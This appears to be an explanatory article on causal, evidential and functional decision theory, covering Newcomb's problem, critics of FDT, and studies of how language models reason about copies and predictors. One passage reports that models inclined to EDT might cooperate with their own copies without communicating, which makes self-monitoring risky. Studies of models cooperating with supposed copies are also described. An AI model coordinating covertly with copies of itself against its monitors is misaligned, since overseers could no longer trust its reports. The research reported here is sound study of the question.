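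In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for about 14% of the larger group, chosen at random. It is right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, which is far above the accuracy at which EDT starts to favor taking one box. But if players knew their group and how the predictor treated it, their choice would give them no further evidence about what is in the opaque box.

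An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 suggests that such predictions are possible. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but according to Neal, a simple rule based on those earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. He thinks this is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

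Neal's case for taking both boxes relies on a simpler game. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box, and leaves them all empty if most people take both. You know that 80% of people choose the same way, but not which way. If you consider yourself typical, choosing one box is evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. One-boxers in this game therefore can't defend their choice by pointing out that they end up richer.

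In the full problem, something in your background, perhaps your genes or the books you have read, connects your choice with the forecast. Neal thinks that if you knew what the connection was, you would clearly do best to take both boxes, just as the person with the lesion would do best to smoke. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know which one is real.

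Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, rejects this kind of inference. Your choice is a sign of what the box contains only until you learn about the connection, so he sees the situations before and after as different problems, which may have different answers. Neal's argument will therefore convince only someone who already thinks that a sign you can't influence should not affect your choice.

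It is also a bigger problem for EDT than for Soares. Your height and education would be the same whatever you were about to choose, so a predictor who used them would not clearly meet Soares's amended definition. An FDT agent might also take both boxes. It would have a reason to take just one box only if enough of the people in the sham games had chosen by the same procedure it uses.

Neal treats a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time differently. He thinks it would have to simulate each player's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond current technology and may be impossible in principle. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so that while you were deliberating you could not tell whether you were the player or the simulation. Suppose the chances are even. If you are the player, leaving the second box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, choosing one box causes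 the predictor to put in the million. A CDT agent that wants the real player to do well then values one-boxing above two-boxing by:

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

A player who may be the predictor's simulation has purely causal reasons to take one box. Neal still regards the player and the simulation as separate choosers. He calculates that if the predictor ran three simulations and went with the majority, each chooser should randomise, taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times, for an average gain of eight cents over always taking one box.

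Soares suggested that you might be the simulation only as one aid to reaching the right answer, and he doesn't need it to be true. In *Notes on can you control the past*, he says the box is full because his algorithm one-boxes, and that he is not the instance the predictor examined. He would still take one box if he were certain he was the real player, whereas Neal's CDT agent would take both. Neal's argument doesn't help CDT in the mirror token trade either. Neither copy's move causes the other's, so a CDT agent that cares only about its own winnings keeps its token.

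Neal leaves AI players out of the standard problem. A predictor could copy a program running on an ordinary digital computer, run the copy faster in the same artificial surroundings, and forecast the original's choice perfectly. He finds this case interesting but doubts that the right choice for an AI must be the right choice for a human. One might first have to settle whether two identical runs of a program produce two conscious beings or one. His defence of CDT is therefore about people, whereas Soares was mainly concerned with machines.

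### Schwarz's objection to functional decision theory

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his reasons. His main objection is that FDT gives terrible advice to people who are already in trouble. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. According to Schwarz, an FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. He finds this irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

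His figures make the example less clear than he suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of refusing saves money only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets refusers less than one time in a million. An FDT agent facing a less accurate blackmailer would pay the dollar too. But the objection still applies if the price is $1,000, as in the FDT paper's own example, because an unlucky FDT agent who met a very accurate blackmailer would then accept ruin rather than pay.

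A commenter on Schwarz's post gave the best answer. If the blackmailer is never wrong, someone who would refuse never receives the demand, so the case in which FDT does worse can't arise. If the blackmailer is occasionally wrong, the case does arise, but so rarely that FDT agents still do better overall. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average. But he thinks it is better to test a theory across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he expects CDT to do better on that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

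Schwarz also offers a case in which he thinks FDT agents don't do better even on average. A man is sure that having a child would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having the child. The commenter replied that the story is inconsistent because it needs an endless line of such fathers, since the first one would have had no reason to make himself miserable. Schwarz answered that he had not meant that the father's choice was certain to match the son's.

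Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should consider how others would treat it, but he would change the agent's desires rather than its decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, and one that cared about its twin as much as itself would cooperate. Such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

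## How language models handle copies and predictors

Neal left AI players out of his argument, but they are the most likely to meet a copy. People who want an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, tend to choose one of the few most capable models, so two agents that bargain with each other may run on the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that models from different companies also make similar errors and similar strategic choices.

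Exact copies are rarer, because two agents would need the same model, compressed in the same way, with the same software around it and the same instructions. Even then they could make different moves, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Such copies have the same probability of cooperating, but their moves are less closely linked than those of Soares's two deterministic programs.

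Predictors are ordinary too, since anyone who can run a model can estimate how often it will make a given choice by running it many times. Sometimes a reputation is enough. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that switches at random between careful and aggressive driving from day to day, while nobody else on the road knows which style it is using. The careful days will probably look better, since they prevent accidents and make trips only slightly longer. But once careful cars are common, people learn that the cars give way, and cut in front of them. Careful driving then becomes much slower and somewhat less safe. By Soares's definition this is a Newcomblike problem, because the other drivers act on what they know about how the car decides.

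### Understanding a theory and preferring it

The main test of how models reason about such problems is DTBench (the Decision Theory Benchmark), introduced in 2024 by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%. A typical one asks what CDT would recommend in a given situation. Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box or two. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, so this part of the benchmark can do little to distinguish the best models.

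In the 2024 paper, models that did better on the capability questions also agreed with EDT more often. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether all models favoured EDT equally and the more capable ones just made fewer mistakes in working out what it recommended. They compared questions about the same scenario and found that a model's overall capability still predicted its preference after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario.

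Anthropic found the same correlation in Claude Opus 4.7 and reported it in that model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reproduces the result. Anthropic also found that understanding and agreement with EDT both rose when a model used more computation to answer. However, neither the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 nor the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a decision-theory evaluation in its contents.

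Anthropic has a practical interest in how models handle these problems, because models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating. That could make it risky to have a model monitor itself, but it might also help others cooperate with the model.

The benchmark's creators have since compared developers and found that the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It is 0.55 among OpenAI's models and 0.8 across all the models they tested. They don't know why the correlations differ. For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the preference as well as capability does, so anything that changed steadily between releases could be responsible. One guess is that Anthropic trains more on LessWrong, or on text influenced by it. The creators also looked at computation per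 answer, but the results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

### EDT or FDT?

A model that scores as favoring EDT may favor FDT instead, since the two theories agree on almost every question in the benchmark. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on the Opus 4.7 card, relays Yudkowsky's suggestion for telling them apart, which is to look for models that take one box (as EDT and FDT recommend) but also smoke in the smoking lesion problem (as CDT and FDT recommend).

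In an informal test of seven models in early 2026, six showed this pattern, although Kimi K2.5 expressed little confidence in its answer about smoking. The seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to give a personal answer about smoking. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because EDT's defenders also say the agent should smoke.

The same person then cut the hidden prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. An EDT agent should then take both boxes unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated that taking one box was worth about $990 and taking both was worth about $1,010, but still took one. FDT would also recommend both boxes on those figures, so Grok's answer fitted neither theory. Models may sometimes one-box on the standard problem just because that answer is familiar.

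Anthropic looked for FDT in Mythos 5's reasoning on the attitude questions. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of these it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic thinks a trend towards FDT may describe its models better than a trend towards EDT, but it had no expert labels for what FDT recommends and relied on the model's own view.

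In one transcript, Mythos 5 was given the problem of the letter about a possible scandal, in which an EDT agent pays the sender. Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they defend refusing, and noted that the expected answer was no. This makes it hard to tell whether the model was applying FDT or giving the answer it thought was expected.

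The results for Opus 4.7 fit FDT less well. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, one of the benchmark's creators went through 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. FDT and EDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain the disagreement there. The creator had left out another group of questions that also measure other things. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that follows CDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no every time. The benchmark counts this as a CDT answer, but somebody could easily give it without any view on Newcomb's problem.

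These results can't show which theory is right. The attitude questions have no answer key, because the two camps disagree about the correct answers. Agreement among the capable models doesn't settle the question either, because human experts answer differently. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 39% chose both boxes, more than chose one. The models also learned the subject from people's writing, so their agreement isn't independent of those people's opinions.

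The models' answers also depend on the wording of the question. In one test, Claude Fable took both boxes at first, but took only one when prompted to ignore the philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. When asked directly for the correct decision theory in a different test, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

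Kundu and colleagues tested what models do in a game rather than what they say about theories. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. At this stage, the similarity score in the prompt was not based on any measurement. They collected ten decisions from each model at each similarity level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, they diverged:

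| Model | Behavior as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout, cooperating slightly more often as similarity rises |

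The six models in the first row reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they did not cooperate out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons given, and found that the player's own payoff was important for every model at every level, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as CDT does, so it defected even at 100%.

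Other models read the similarity score, b, as the probability that the opponent would make the same move. They then had to decide what the opponent would do otherwise, and most often assumed it would defect. Under that assumption, with the payoffs of Soares's token trade, a player who gives gets $200 with probability b and nothing otherwise, while a player who keeps always gets $100. Giving is better once b is above 0.5. If an opponent that doesn't match always makes the opposite move instead, the threshold is 0.75, as in the earlier calculation. So two models could use the same evidential reasoning and still disagree at 60% similarity because they made different assumptions about the opponent.

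Kundu and colleagues turned this into a general model of play. Suppose everyone follows some strategy, and one player considers changing to another. In a Nash equilibrium, that player would not gain by changing if all the others kept their strategies. The new model instead assumes that each of the others makes the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is the ordinary Nash test. At b = 1 the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. In the token trade, mutual giving passes the test when b is at least 0.5, because a player who switched to keeping would expect $100b + $300(1 − b), which is then no more than the $200 from giving.

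Much of the models' behavior was less orderly. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers based the scores on actual tests of the models, the choice of test barely affected the results, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same comparison in terms of differences instead of similarities. An EDT or FDT agent has no reason to cooperate because of a number that carries no information about its opponent, so some of this cooperation looks more like a reaction to the word "similar" than an application of either theory.

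Cooperation became more consistent when each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged for itself how similar they were. But the models systematically rated themselves as highly similar to whatever they read. A model that overestimates similarity will give its token to opponents who keep theirs.

### What training rewards

Models don't choose their own training, and some kinds of training may favor CDT. Many models learn partly by reinforcement, which makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward. Bell and colleagues worked out what behavior this produces in one family of learners, which keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

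In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible prize is 5 and the hidden one is 10. The predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If that probability is q, the opaque box is full with probability q whichever action the agent then takes. The average rewards are:

- one box: 10q
- both boxes: 10q + 5

Two-boxing earns 5 more at every value of q, and the agent learns this from experience. It therefore takes both boxes more and more often, so q falls and the opaque box is full less often. The agent ends up with 5 a game, whereas one that always took one box would get 10.

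Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps trying every action and eventually settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each action it uses is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best can't do that, so it never settles.

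The result depends on what information the predictor has. If it predicts the agent's actual choice with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, then one-boxing is followed by more money and ordinary learning will discover this. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because a program can act more or less randomly while the probabilities of its choices remain predictable. An agent that stops experimenting may also keep taking one box because it never discovers that taking both would have paid more.

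In August 2026, researchers showed a similar effect in a language model. They trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the copy 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

The training collected 16 attempts at the same prompt and graded each by its average score against the other 15. It then reinforced attempts that beat the group's average and discouraged those that fell below it. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect:

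- A cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages about −0.07.
- A defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages about 1.07.
- The group's average is 0.5, so the training reinforces defection.

A lone defector among 15 cooperators does even better, scoring 2 against a group average of about 0.94. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, which is also the average, so nothing reinforces cooperation. The procedure never compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors, the comparison that would favor cooperating.

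Kimi learned to defect, and its stated views on decision theory also changed. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to answer CDT as before the training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi called cooperating with a copy irrational in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

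Kimi's abstract answers may have changed without the model adopting a new way of reasoning. One commenter suggested that it may simply associate CDT with defecting in Prisoner's Dilemmas, so that learning to defect made it friendlier to CDT. The researchers have other reasons for caution. They designed the set-up to produce the effect cheaply, and they think a company is very unlikely to train a model on games this close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary multi-agent training might push models towards CDT much more weakly, though there could be far more of it. Deliberate training might also easily reverse the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in commercial models.

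Soares expected a capable agent that started with CDT to rewrite itself and abandon the theory. Kimi couldn't choose which of its reasoning to strengthen. The training procedure did this based on each attempt's own score, without counting the benefit of the whole group behaving the same way. Kimi had mostly favored theories like FDT when it didn't favor CDT, but training pushed it towards CDT.

Commercial models have moved away from CDT as they have improved, even though developers use reinforcement learning heavily. Either their training puts little pressure on them toward CDT, or something else, perhaps the text they learn from, has outweighed that pressure. Soares predicted a shift in this direction, but none of these models made it by examining its own decision theory and rewriting itself.

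Developers could also change how the learner works. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about its surroundings and picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Because the agent evaluates whole policies, it can account for a predictor that responds to them, and it found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far it handles only problems with a few possible outcomes, in which its situation doesn't change between decisions.
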